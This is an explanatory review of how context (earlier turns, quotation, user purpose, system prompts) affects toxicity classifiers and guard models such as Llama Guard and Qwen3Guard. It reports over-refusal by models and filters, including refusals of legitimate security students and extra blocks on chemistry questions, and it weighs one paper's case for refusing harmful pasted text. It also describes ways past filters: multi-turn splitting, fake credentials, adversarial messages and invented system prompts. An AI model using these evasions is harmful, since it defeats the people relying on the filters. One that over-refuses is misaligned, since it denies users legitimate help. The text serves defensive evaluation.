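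The two scores can't support that conclusion because the correct answers changed along with the input. The first classifier was scored against labels from people who saw each tweet alone, and the second against labels from people who had read the thread. Swear words were a much weaker guide to the in-context labels, so the second task was harder regardless of the input. The second set also had fewer abusive tweets, but when the researchers made the numbers equal, a gap remained, with scores of 0.903 and 0.772.

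The experiment lacks a control classifier that reads only the target tweet but is trained and scored on the in-context labels. A score of 0.70 for that classifier would mean that the preceding tweet helps, and a score of 0.80 would mean that it hurts. The experiment does allow a fair comparison of different amounts of context, because those runs share the same labels. BERT scored 0.766 with one earlier tweet and 0.756 with all of them, and the researchers found no significant effect of context length.

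*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* lists three earlier studies in which adding news headlines, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points.

### Graphs and information about the person addressed

Nouri and colleagues' graph model had an F1 of 0.762 on Reddit threads, compared with 0.745 for BERT without the rest of the thread. Joining the same comments into one text gave 0.742, but that test also replaced BERT with Longformer, a model that accepts longer inputs, so the lower score may not be due to joining the comments. The graph model did best with three layers, although its results with two to five layers did not differ significantly.

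The paper also gives separate scores for comments that annotators needed the thread to judge. On these, the graph model was right 74.1% of the time and BERT alone 70.7%. Nearly all of these comments were abusive, so the percentages are close to recall. On comments that didn't need context, the figures were 84.2% and 81.7%. The paper emphasises the larger gain on the first group, but the two gains, 3.4 and 2.5 points, differ by only 0.9 points, and each score has a margin of error of one to three points.

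Oddly, the thread helped almost as much with comments that people could judge without it, possibly because abusive comments often appear together. A classifier that finds insults elsewhere in a thread can raise its score for every comment there, and will often be right, without working out what any particular reply means. In one test case, though, the model did seem to need a specific earlier comment. It had to classify the reply "No u", and the homophobic insult that explained it was three replies further up. The model missed the abuse with one or two layers but caught it with three or more.

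In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) added information about the person being addressed. For each of 153,144 Twitter replies, they described the parent tweet by its text, its author's account, and measurements such as sentence length, sentiment and the number of abusive words. BERT's F1 rose from 0.70 with the reply's text alone to 0.82 with the best combination. Account details such as follower count contributed almost nothing.

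These figures are very weak evidence about whether context helps, because the labels came from Perspective. If Perspective scored each reply by itself, the correct label depends only on the reply's words, and the parent adds no further information. The extra features helped BERT imitate Perspective, perhaps because many of them describe the reply itself, including its sentiment and length. Adding only the parent's text left BERT at 0.70 and made the other three classifiers worse. The researchers checked some of Perspective's labels by hand and found reasonable agreement, but people who agree with most labels may still disagree with the few that depend on the thread.

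### Current language models with and without the parent

Large language models have read far more conversation than any of these classifiers, so one might expect them to use a parent message as people do. Yue and Vance tested Anthropic's Haiku, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma on the news comments of Xenos and colleagues and found that the parent shifted their labels in the opposite direction. They measured how many times likelier a toxic label is on a reply to a toxic comment than on a reply to a civil one:

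| Labeller | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Haiku | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |

Part of the explanation is a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks milder next to a toxic parent comment. When shown the parent, Haiku flagged 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of toxic replies to civil ones, while Qwen flagged 17% and 27%. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 68% and 65%, so the parent raised its detection rate by 1 percentage point for replies to toxic comments and 8 points for replies to civil ones. Showing the parent would therefore help moderators least in heated arguments.

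The contrast effect also matters for training data. Because few comments have been labelled in context, *ToxiREX* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label about 125,000 Reddit comments in their threads, and kept just under 3,000 comments labelled by native speakers for testing. A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels performed nearly as well as a large one at much lower cost, though all the models left much room for improvement. If GPT-4o is also more lenient towards replies to toxic comments, models trained on its labels will probably be more lenient too.

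A description of the setting may be easier for a model to use than the preceding message. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a test on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. This fits the finding of Ljubešić and colleagues that the subject of a video often determined how people labelled the comments below it. One description can be used for every comment under the same video. But people wrote these descriptions by hand, and the comments sometimes turned to subjects the description did not mention.

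### Replies that are unsafe only as replies

A small minority of replies in comment sections are harmful only in context. Researchers working on chatbots had reason to study such replies directly, because a chatbot that answers "I agree" to a racist remark has given a harmful reply that contains no offensive words.

Dinan and colleagues paid crowd-workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe. The workers first wrote single messages, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The researchers then showed the workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for the next message. The average score rose to 2.89, although the workers faced the strongest single-message classifier so far. In one example, a person says that they love to read, and the worker answers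 "reading the menu doesnt count".

The researchers collected 3,000 of these messages, mixed them with nine times as many harmless ones, and trained new classifiers with and without the conversation. Adding the conversation, with markers for the earlier turns, raised BERT's F1 from 0.590 to 0.664. For fastText, a simpler classifier that averages the vectors of all the words it receives, F1 fell from 0.371 to 0.236, presumably because the conversation's many words outweighed the few in the reply. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse that people direct at chatbots, likewise found that two simple classifiers got worse as they received more turns.

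Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a larger collection called DiaSafety, with about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply. They removed replies that were openly offensive, so that every unsafe reply in the collection should look safe alone. They then trained RoBERTa to identify five kinds of unsafe reply:

| Kind of reply | F1 without context | F1 with context |
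|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic remark | 0.809 | 0.945 |
| Offends the user indirectly | 0.630 | 0.852 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 0.592 | 0.772 |
| Gives medical advice without qualifications | 0.909 | 0.945 |
| Expresses a biased opinion of a group | 0.486 | 0.660 |
| Safe | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| Average | 0.706 | 0.840 |

The average gain of 13 points is several times the gain on comment threads. The 13-point gain was measured on a collection in which every unsafe reply depends on context, so it can't be used to predict the gain on ordinary traffic.

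An average of 0.706 without context is surprisingly high for replies that all look safe. The wording of some replies hints at the correct label, since a reply that names a drug and a dose is probably medical advice, and one that starts with "I agree" is agreeing with something. The researchers also took some examples from existing sources, using medical consultations as unsafe examples and sympathetic replies to people in distress as safe ones, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising where a text came from. Both versions had access to these clues, and either might do worse on new conversations.

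Existing filters did badly on the DiaSafety dataset. When Perspective scored only the reply, its F1 for unsafe replies was 0.115. Adding the user's message raised that to 0.577 but lowered F1 for safe replies from 0.702 to 0.588, because many of the users' messages were themselves toxic. A filter that scores the combined text will tend to flag a reply that objects to a slur as well as one that endorses it. Perspective's overall F1 on the combined text was 0.583, compared with 0.508 for random guessing.

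Classifiers built for conversation were not much better. The one from Dinan and colleagues scored 0.593, and a 2021 successor trained on people's attempts to provoke chatbots scored 0.665. Sun and colleagues think both relied on wording and largely ignored context because many unsafe replies in the training data could be identified by their words alone. Their own classifier scored 0.857 on the same test, but it had the advantage of having been trained on DiaSafety.

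They recommended checking a chatbot's replies in two steps. An ordinary toxicity detector reads the reply alone, and if the reply passes, a context-aware classifier reads it with the user's message. They tested three chatbots of the time this way, using messages chosen to provoke unsafe replies. All three had more trouble avoiding replies that were unsafe in context than openly offensive ones. Blenderbot, the safest overall, tended to agree with toxic remarks, possibly because its developers had trained it to show empathy. Many guard models, the separate safety filters around today's chatbots, can do both checks at once by reading the reply together with the message that prompted it.

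## Quoted text and the user's purpose

Even when a filter processes every message in a conversation, it may fail to detect whether the user means the words or is quoting someone else, or why the user wants the answer. Sometimes the message makes this clear and the filter misinterprets it. In other cases, the right label depends on the user's job or the product they are using, which the text may omit or misstate.

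### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "Dan said 'bananas'" only mentions it. Similarly, people can assert a claim or repeat it in order to reject it. A filter that responds mainly to the words will flag both a person who writes that vaccines rewrite DNA and a person who replies that "vaccines rewrite DNA" is a myth.

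Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (NLP is natural language processing). They used pairs of texts, each a hateful or false statement and a rebuttal, and first asked OpenAI's models whether each text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the hate rebuttals and 23% of the misinformation rebuttals. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often, but it mistook use for mention in half of the false statements.

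The researchers then asked a more practical question, whether each text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The results for hate speech were:

| System | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult score | 4% ± 4 | 61% ± 10 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% ± 8 | 37% ± 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% ± 6 | 22% ± 8 |
| GPT-4 | 9% ± 5 | 20% ± 8 |

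GPT-4's error rate on the use–mention question was 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 29% because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 90 hate rebuttals. The misinformation collection was larger, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of its rebuttals, give or take two points. A classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 98% of them, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the topic.

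GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of rebuttals as harmful when it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.5% when it had read the mention correctly. The first mistake may not have caused the second, since a subtle rebuttal could cause both. GPT-4 was more likely to pass rebuttals that used blunt words such as "fake" and "lies", and more likely to flag those containing "mRNA" or "vaccine". Quotation marks didn't help, as GPT-4 flagged 25% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained them and 10% of the rest, although only about 20 rebuttals did. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially harsh.

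Their prompting experiment is better evidence of cause. They explained the distinction to GPT-4, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples and asked it to reason step by step. False positives fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. With the explanation but no examples or step-by-step reasoning, the rates fell to 5.4% and 7.3%.

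The full prompt also made GPT-4 miss about 2.4 more of every 100 hateful statements, but it wrongly flagged about 7.3 fewer of every 100 rebuttals. On a site where hateful statements outnumber rebuttals by more than three to one, the added misses would therefore outnumber the false alarms avoided. A site might still want to use the full prompt, because deleting a rebuttal silences someone arguing against abuse.

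Most of these errors differ from those caused by a missing parent message. A rebuttal usually contains the words that reject the claim, so a single-message classifier has the information it needs and could improve by interpreting the message more accurately.

Newer models than GPT-4 probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the latest test gives little idea of how many fewer. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Roman letters. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur for a woman, and one of them condemns it. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of these sentences correctly, but it labelled both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs.

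A frontier language model classified all 40 templates correctly, but it had helped write the test, and it did not judge the 416 sentences that the researchers generated from those templates. Some labels are also debatable. The paper's main example labels "She was called [SLUR]" as misogynistic, although the speaker could be reporting abuse, and the model marked two templates of this kind as borderline. Yadav and Bhardwaj provide a program for testing other models but had not yet run it.

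They also show how easily a test of this skill can go wrong. In an existing collection of 500 Hinglish comments, somebody had replaced the offensive words with placeholders. The placeholders appeared only in the misogynistic comments, so a rule that flagged every comment containing one scored 100%.

### Pasted text and the instruction that comes with it

People often give language models text that somebody else wrote. A moderator may ask whether a post breaks the rules, a journalist may want a summary of an extremist leaflet, and a tenant may need a landlord's threatening letter translated. To judge such a request, a filter has to separate the user's request from the pasted text and consider both. The leaflet alone doesn't show whether the user wants to report on it or make it more persuasive, and a request like "translate this" doesn't show what the leaflet says. A filter that confuses the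 two may attribute the landlord's threat to the tenant. The language model can make a related mistake and follow a command inside the pasted text, which attackers exploit in prompt injection.

Even when all of this is clear, researchers disagree about what the model should do. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that it should stop when it encounters harmful material, as a professional translator would. They cite a translators' code of ethics that they say requires members to refuse texts that could harm the public interest. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks, such as translating, polishing and summarising, and gave every combination to nine models. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response 36% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 39%, compared with 22% for the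 older GPT-4 Turbo. Across all nine models, the rate was 51% for translation and 40% for summaries, but only 7% when the model wrote its own posts on the text's topic.

These rates largely measure how often the models did what the user asked. OpenAI's moderation service selected the harmful texts and also classified the responses, so it would probably flag an accurate translation of a text it had already flagged. Its labels matched human labels on about 80% of a sample of responses. The tasks also gave no reason for the request, so a model could not tell whether the user was a moderator or a propagandist.

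*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), by contrast, counts it as an error when a model refuses to translate a harmful-sounding sentence or to say whether its tone is positive or negative. It does not apply this rule to rephrasing, because a request to rephrase something can itself be harmful.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different material. The example sentences in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* are single questions, and translating a question about how to commit a crime doesn't answer it. The texts that Chu and colleagues used are about 300 tokens (word fragments) long, and some contain instructions, which a translation would pass on to new readers. A useful test is what someone could gain from the model's output alone. If a moderator asks for a yes-or-no verdict on a post, the output contains nothing a reader could misuse, whatever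 the post contains.

That test works less well for hateful or extremist writing, because a faithful translation could be equally useful to a court and a recruiter. Gligorić and colleagues list journalism, teaching, legal disclosures and personal testimony among the situations in which people need to repeat harmful statements. In those cases, the filter needs information about who is asking and why.

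Harmful passages can also be harder to detect in long documents. When Chu and colleagues placed harmful passages among longer harmless ones, the detection rates of four safety filters fell by at least 25 percentage points. Scoring each passage separately would avoid this problem but would cut the passages off from the user's instruction.

### The same request in different settings

A question about lethal doses of a medicine is routine from a hospital pharmacist but worrying from someone who has just said they feel hopeless. Security analysts have to ask how intrusions work, and novelists have to write threats for their villains. In companion apps, where users role-play with an invented character, a threat may be part of a story the user chose. But a user in real distress may also speak through a character, so the fictional setting doesn't make every line harmless.

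Researchers can measure how much the setting matters by keeping a request the same and changing the description of who is asking and why. *CASE-Bench* (2025) does this with contexts based on contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Sun, Zhan and colleagues found that context had a statistically significant effect on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). They also found notable mismatches between the judgements of people and language models, particularly for commercial models in safe contexts.

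*CASE-Bench* tests 450 harmful-looking requests, each in one safe and one unsafe context, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Seven models agreed with the human majority between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. If people always gave the intended label, a model that ignored the context would agree half the time, so these models were using the context. All seven are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

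The experiment presented each context as fact, so neither the people nor the models had to judge whether it was true. Its results show how much a filter could improve with accurate context, but a real filter usually has only the user's claim about the context.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) compares how evaluators rated the same advice with and without knowing the user's circumstances. The advice was about health and money, and came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who knew nothing of the user's circumstances rated its safety 5 out of 7, while those who knew them rated it 3. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* makes a similar case for testing models with and without the user's background, and provides 14,000 scenarios for doing so. Nobody in these cases has a harmful purpose, but advice that is safe for most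 people can still hurt a particular reader, and a filter that reads only the advice will miss this.

### The operator's system prompt

The company that builds a product on a language model, known as the operator, usually places its own instructions before the conversation. In these instructions, called the system prompt, the operator might state that the product serves veterinary staff or tells horror stories. Users normally can't edit the system prompt, so it is a better source of information about the setting than anything they type.

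Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which block help with chemical weapons, include one that reads the user's side of the conversation along with the system prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions for this classifier, which tell it to interpret the conversation in the context of the system prompt and to check the system prompt itself for harmful content. The second check is necessary because an attacker can become an operator and write a system prompt describing an imaginary laboratory. A separate classifier reads only the model's response.

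These classifiers caused many more false alarms in chemistry than elsewhere:

| Test material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| General traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38% more than without them |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% |

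Claude had already refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry conversations, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the share that got no answer. That increase is about nine times the increase on general traffic, so an average over all users hides most of the effect on chemists. Some of the extra blocks may have been correct, since the appendix describes selecting conversations about chemistry but no separate check that they were harmless.

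Missing context can't be the main reason for the 26%, because the MMLU questions also came without context and the classifiers blocked few of them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on GPQA to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. They did not score the same conversations with and without a system prompt, so the results don't show how much the instruction to consider the system prompt helped.

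Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did vary the system prompt while keeping the requests the same. They tested 13 language models with eight kinds of prompt, including ones that told the model to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests, or to ask for clarification. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Two quantities then describe the model:

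d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse anything.

System prompts mostly changed c. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the choice of model and the clarity of the wording left unexplained, but only 8% of that variation in d′. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the "refuse" prompts (average c of 0.30) than under the "answer" prompts (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. An operator could get much the same effect by moving a filter's threshold. The result is less certain for the three most advanced models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers tested each on no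 more than 30 requests.

But these system prompts contained only instructions on how the models should behave, with no facts about the users. The correct label for each request also stayed the same under every prompt. If a prompt had identified all users as poison-control nurses, and a model had rightly answered more questions about poisons, this scoring would have counted the extra answers as mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that general instructions to be careful don't make a model more discerning, but it didn't test whether true information about the setting would.

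Safety judges, which are language models that label requests as safe or unsafe, seem to use some kinds of added information better than others. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. On 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. But when the researchers changed the safety policy, for example to permit a category that judges normally treat as unsafe, the judges mostly kept to what they had learned in training. A filter may therefore keep blocking violent content even after an operator tells it that its users are crime writers.

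### A stated purpose is easy to fake

The main objection to considering a user's purpose is that anyone can claim a good one. If a claim such as "I'm a nurse" gets a request answered, people with bad intentions will learn to make it.

Whether the sentence should count for anything depends on who tends to write it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given the claim = odds of harm × P(claim | harmful sender) / P(claim | harmless sender).

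Suppose 20 of 1,000 people who send a request mean harm. If harmful and harmless senders are equally likely to claim a professional purpose, the claim doesn't help distinguish them. But if half of the harmful senders claim one because they expect a refusal, and only 5% of the harmless senders do, then 10 harmful and 49 harmless people make the claim. Harmful senders are 17% of this group, compared with 2% of all senders. A filter would then be right to treat the claim as a warning sign, even though most of the people making it are honest.

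Some models do seem to react this way. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students made while defending computer networks in a supervised competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When a request also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused half of those that mentioned authorization and 29% of those that did not.

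Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers removed the mentions, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This result is less conclusive than it looks because only about one request in twenty mentioned authorization, so the drop amounts to roughly ten requests. The paper also describes rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If the researchers retried only those, the rate could only fall, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt even without changes. Retrying the same requests unaltered would have shown whether removing the mentions caused the drop.

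Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones, or that the claim draws attention to how sensitive the request is. Either way, the models misjudged these users, because every claim in the competition was true. How far a claim can be trusted depends on who uses the product, and a model trained on examples of attacks will have seen disproportionately many false claims.

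One reply to the objection is to set the claim aside and consider everyone who would plausibly send the same words. Let p be the share who mean harm, B the benefit of answering a harmless sender, and H the extra harm from answering a harmful one. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B / (B + H).

If the harm (H) is 99 times the benefit, the model should answer only when the share of senders who mean harm (p) is below 1%. It should refuse a request on a public chatbot where p is 2%, but answer the same request through a hospital's internal tool, where p is perhaps 0.5%. The setting changes who is asking, so the filter doesn't need to rely on any particular user's claims. H should include only the harm from what the answer adds to information people can easily find elsewhere. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can observe p directly, and for the most serious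 harms even a tiny p is too high.

A filter that checks the response can block working instructions for a chemical weapon without assessing the user's motive, because the instructions are dangerous whatever reason the user gave. This is the best approach when the information itself is dangerous, but it helps much less with financial advice that is unsafe only for certain readers, or with a translated leaflet that could be evidence or propaganda. It also blocks the few researchers who have a legitimate need for the dangerous material.

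The remaining option is to verify who the user is. Campbell and colleagues point out that in real security work, authorization is explicit, tied to a person's role and open to audit. A company could check a user's employer or professional licence once and pass the result to the filter through a separate channel that the user can't write to. If one in ten harmless senders from the earlier example has a verified account, but only one in 1,000 harmful senders does, then about 0.02% of verified users are harmful senders, down from the original 2%.

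Verification would exclude many people with good reasons to ask, including students, hobbyists and freelancers, and would require the company to keep records of users' identities. It also confirms a person's role without showing what they intend to do with a particular answer. It would not affect a filter like the judges Alloula and colleagues tested unless its developers also trained it to change its verdict for verified users.

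## How filters for language models take in a conversation

Guard models are filters that label a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Many accept several turns of a conversation but may not classify the conversation as a whole. One filter may receive ten turns and label only the last, while another labels each of the ten separately and never compares them. What a guard model can catch depends on both the text it receives and the part of that text its label describes.

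| What the filter reads | What the label describes | What the filter still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | That message | Requests that depend on earlier turns, and anything the model writes |
| Every message, separately | Each message | Harm that no single message contains |
| A prompt and its response | The response | Meaning that comes from earlier exchanges |
| Latest message with its history | The latest message | Harm that lies in the sequence of turns |
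| Full transcript | The whole conversation | Which turn was responsible, often until it is too late to act |
| Input, plus the response as the model writes it | The response so far | Later words that change the meaning of earlier ones |

### Checking messages one at a time

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models that Qwen (2025), an AI team at Alibaba, released for anyone to use. The code in its model card checks a prompt by passing in a single user message. This is enough to stop an openly harmful request before the model answers, but a follow-up such as "and what about the second one?" is unclear without the earlier messages.

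Some filters read only the latest message even when the rest is available. Drupal, a system for building websites, has guardrail plugins that check what people type to a chatbot. abhisekmazumdar reported in *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* that two of these plugins receive the full chat history but examine only its final message. In the example given, the user sends a message that a guardrail would normally catch, then a harmless one, and the check passes.

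The guardrail would have caught the first message if it had run when that message arrived. The fault matters most when no filter has checked the earlier turns. This can easily happen because some chat services keep no record between requests. In Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French AI company's guide to its filters, a standard chat request includes the full list of messages. The program sending the request supplies that list, and nothing guarantees that a filter has checked the older messages.

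One solution abhisekmazumdar proposed is to scan every user message separately. If f is the scoring model and u₁ to uₜ are the user's messages, the filter would block the request when

max{f(u₁), …, f(uₜ)} ≥ τ.

A request split between two messages would still pass the scan if each half looked harmless. A wrongly flagged message would stay in the history, so the filter would block every later turn until the user started a new conversation.

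Mistral has one service for scoring raw text and another for scoring conversations. The raw-text service scores each message in a list separately. In Mistral's example, a remark about the lovely weather scores close to zero in every category, while a remark about planning to take over the world scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content. Most people would assume the second remark was a joke, and the surrounding conversation would probably confirm it, but the raw-text service doesn't receive that context. The conversation service does, but Mistral's guide doesn't specify which turn its score describes, so a developer who sees a high score may not know whether the latest message or an earlier one caused it.

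### Reading a response beside its prompt

Mistral also offers guardrails that run automatically with each request, but these check only the input, so they can't catch a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless. Many guard models therefore check responses too, and treat this as a separate task because "unsafe" means something different for a response than for a prompt. Under Qwen's policy, a prompt is unsafe if it raises a harmful topic or tries to draw out a harmful answer, while a response is unsafe if it delivers harmful content, so a refusal is safe even when the prompt is unsafe.

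A filter usually needs the prompt to judge a response. The Qwen model card supplies both. So does *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's guide to its Llama Guard models, which describes the user's message as "important context for the evaluation". Given both, a filter can recognise that "I agree" endorses a racist remark, but it can't use anything from earlier in the conversation. Suppose a man mentions that his former wife has a restraining order against him, and three turns later asks "Where does she work now?" The question and its answer look ordinary by themselves.

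An operator can check prompts, responses or both. The Llama Guard 4 model card on NVIDIA's website reports that, in some internal tests, checking prompts reduced safety violations more than checking responses did, but also caused more refusals. This is unsurprising, since a filter that checks prompts can block a borderline one that the model would have answered responsibly.

Qwen found that safety labels differ more between datasets for prompts than for responses. It attributes this to some dataset builders accepting borderline prompts and trusting the model to answer safely, while others want to block the prompts themselves. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on an operator's policy. The operator decides whether to block this content, and the better choice varies by dataset. On prompts from the ToxicChat dataset,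 the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 0.828 if controversial content counts as safe and 0.689 if it counts as unsafe. On the stricter Aegis dataset, the figures are 0.760 and 0.914.

Qwen didn't train the model to recognise when it lacks context, although the description of this label suggests that it can. Qwen trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other, and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. The label therefore identifies text near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A bland reply that is harmful only because of an earlier turn may be far from that boundary.

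### What Llama Guard reads

Researchers describe Llama Guard, one of the best-known guard models, in incompatible ways. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) include it among defences that evaluate each user message in isolation, and they tested what they call a multi-turn adaptation of Llama Guard 3. But *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model, states that the model's input is a conversation with one or more turns. The input also contains a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the model, and the required output format. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score.

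Both descriptions are partly right, because the first Llama Guard could accept a long conversation but its training data contained only single exchanges. Inan and colleagues took only the first human message from each conversation in a public collection and had a Llama model write one response to each. This produced 13,997 prompts and responses, three-quarters of which were used for training. The data therefore had no examples of an earlier exchange changing the meaning of a later one.

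Meta also changed what the label describes. Its instructions for the first version of Llama Guard call for a verdict on the user or the model "in the above conversation", which could cover any of their messages. From the second version onwards, the instructions call for a verdict on only the last message, and the guide to Llama Guard 3 keeps this wording. In Meta's example for Llama Guard 4, the user asks what colour an apple is and then what colour the sky is. The guard model receives all four messages but judges only the final answer.

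Recent versions of Llama Guard read the conversation but score only the last message. If the third turn is harmful and the fifth is harmless, the correct verdict after the fifth turn is "safe". An operator who wants to catch the third turn has to run the filter when that turn arrives. The model is also not instructed to flag a harmless last message when the conversation as a whole is heading toward something dangerous.

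The software around the model can narrow its input further. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's guide to a library that runs many guard models, specifies an input of one user prompt and at most one response. A developer who uses Llama Guard through this library gets a filter for single exchanges, even if Meta's format allows more. Results reported for "Llama Guard" are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers say how much of the conversation they passed in.

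According to Qwen's technical report, the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text receives the "dialogue context" and labels the user's latest query or the model's response. But Qwen describes the 1.19 million training items simply as prompts and responses, and tested the model on benchmarks of the same kind, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it uses a long history. Sun and colleagues found that earlier classifiers built for conversation made little use of the context they received. Researchers could test a guard model for this by keeping the last message fixed, changing the history so that the correct label changes, and counting how often the model's label changes too.

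### One label for a whole conversation

A filter that labels the full transcript can flag a conversation even if no single message in it is harmful. But if it waits for the conversation to end, it can only report harm, not prevent it. Its designers also have to decide whose behaviour the label covers. When a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the conversation counts as unsafe if the label covers the user and safe if it covers only the model.

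In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied how a guard model handles the same risk when it appears as a prompt, a response or a conversation. They had a language model turn 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into conversations of 5 to 12 turns, as well as logs of AI agents using tools. They then used 100 cases held out of training to examine how the smallest Qwen3Guard model represents these texts internally. On a two-dimensional map of the representations, safe and unsafe prompts were reasonably well separated, as were safe and unsafe responses, but safe and unsafe conversations were mixed together.

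The researchers also checked whether the text closest to each item, by the model's internal measure, came from the same case. It did for only 3% of items, but the figure rose to 43% after they trained the model to place different versions of a case near each other. A guard model could separate safe from unsafe text perfectly without matching each conversation to its prompt, so the low starting figure doesn't necessarily indicate poor filtering.

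The versions also differ in content and in what their labels describe. Each conversation had to present a new case with the same label and difficulty as its source, without copying it. A conversation's label describes the assistant's behaviour, whereas a prompt's label describes the user's request. If the model represents a harmful request differently from a conversation in which an assistant complies with one, that may reflect a real difference between the two.

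Pham and colleagues don't report how often the guard model mislabels conversations compared with prompts and responses, which is what an operator would most want to know. Their training raised the model's average F1 from 0.24 to 0.69 on three benchmarks of agent logs and custom policies, and barely changed its F1 on ordinary prompts and responses. On the agent-log benchmark, the trained model's F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that a filter would get by flagging everything if half the logs were unsafe.

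The conversations contributed little to these gains. Leaving them out of training lowered F1 by no more than 0.004 on any of the three benchmarks, whereas leaving out the single-agent logs lowered it by up to 0.043. The results give some reason to suspect that a guard model trained on prompts and responses will handle dialogues badly, but they don't show how badly.

### Judging a response as the model writes it

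Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the filter waits for the complete response, the user may already have read the harmful part. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids the wait by judging the prompt first and then every token of the response as it appears. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, the label at each token takes all the preceding tokens into account, so it describes the response up to that point.

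Let x be the input and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the response. If g is the scoring model, the filter blocks the response when

max{g(x, y₁), g(x, y₁, y₂), …, g(x, y₁, …, yₙ)} ≥ τ.

*NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper that introduces a streaming filter, also tests existing streaming filters for comparison. For each of these, it counts a response as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. Mozilla.ai's software for *Qwen3Guard-Stream* similarly reports the most severe label that any token received.

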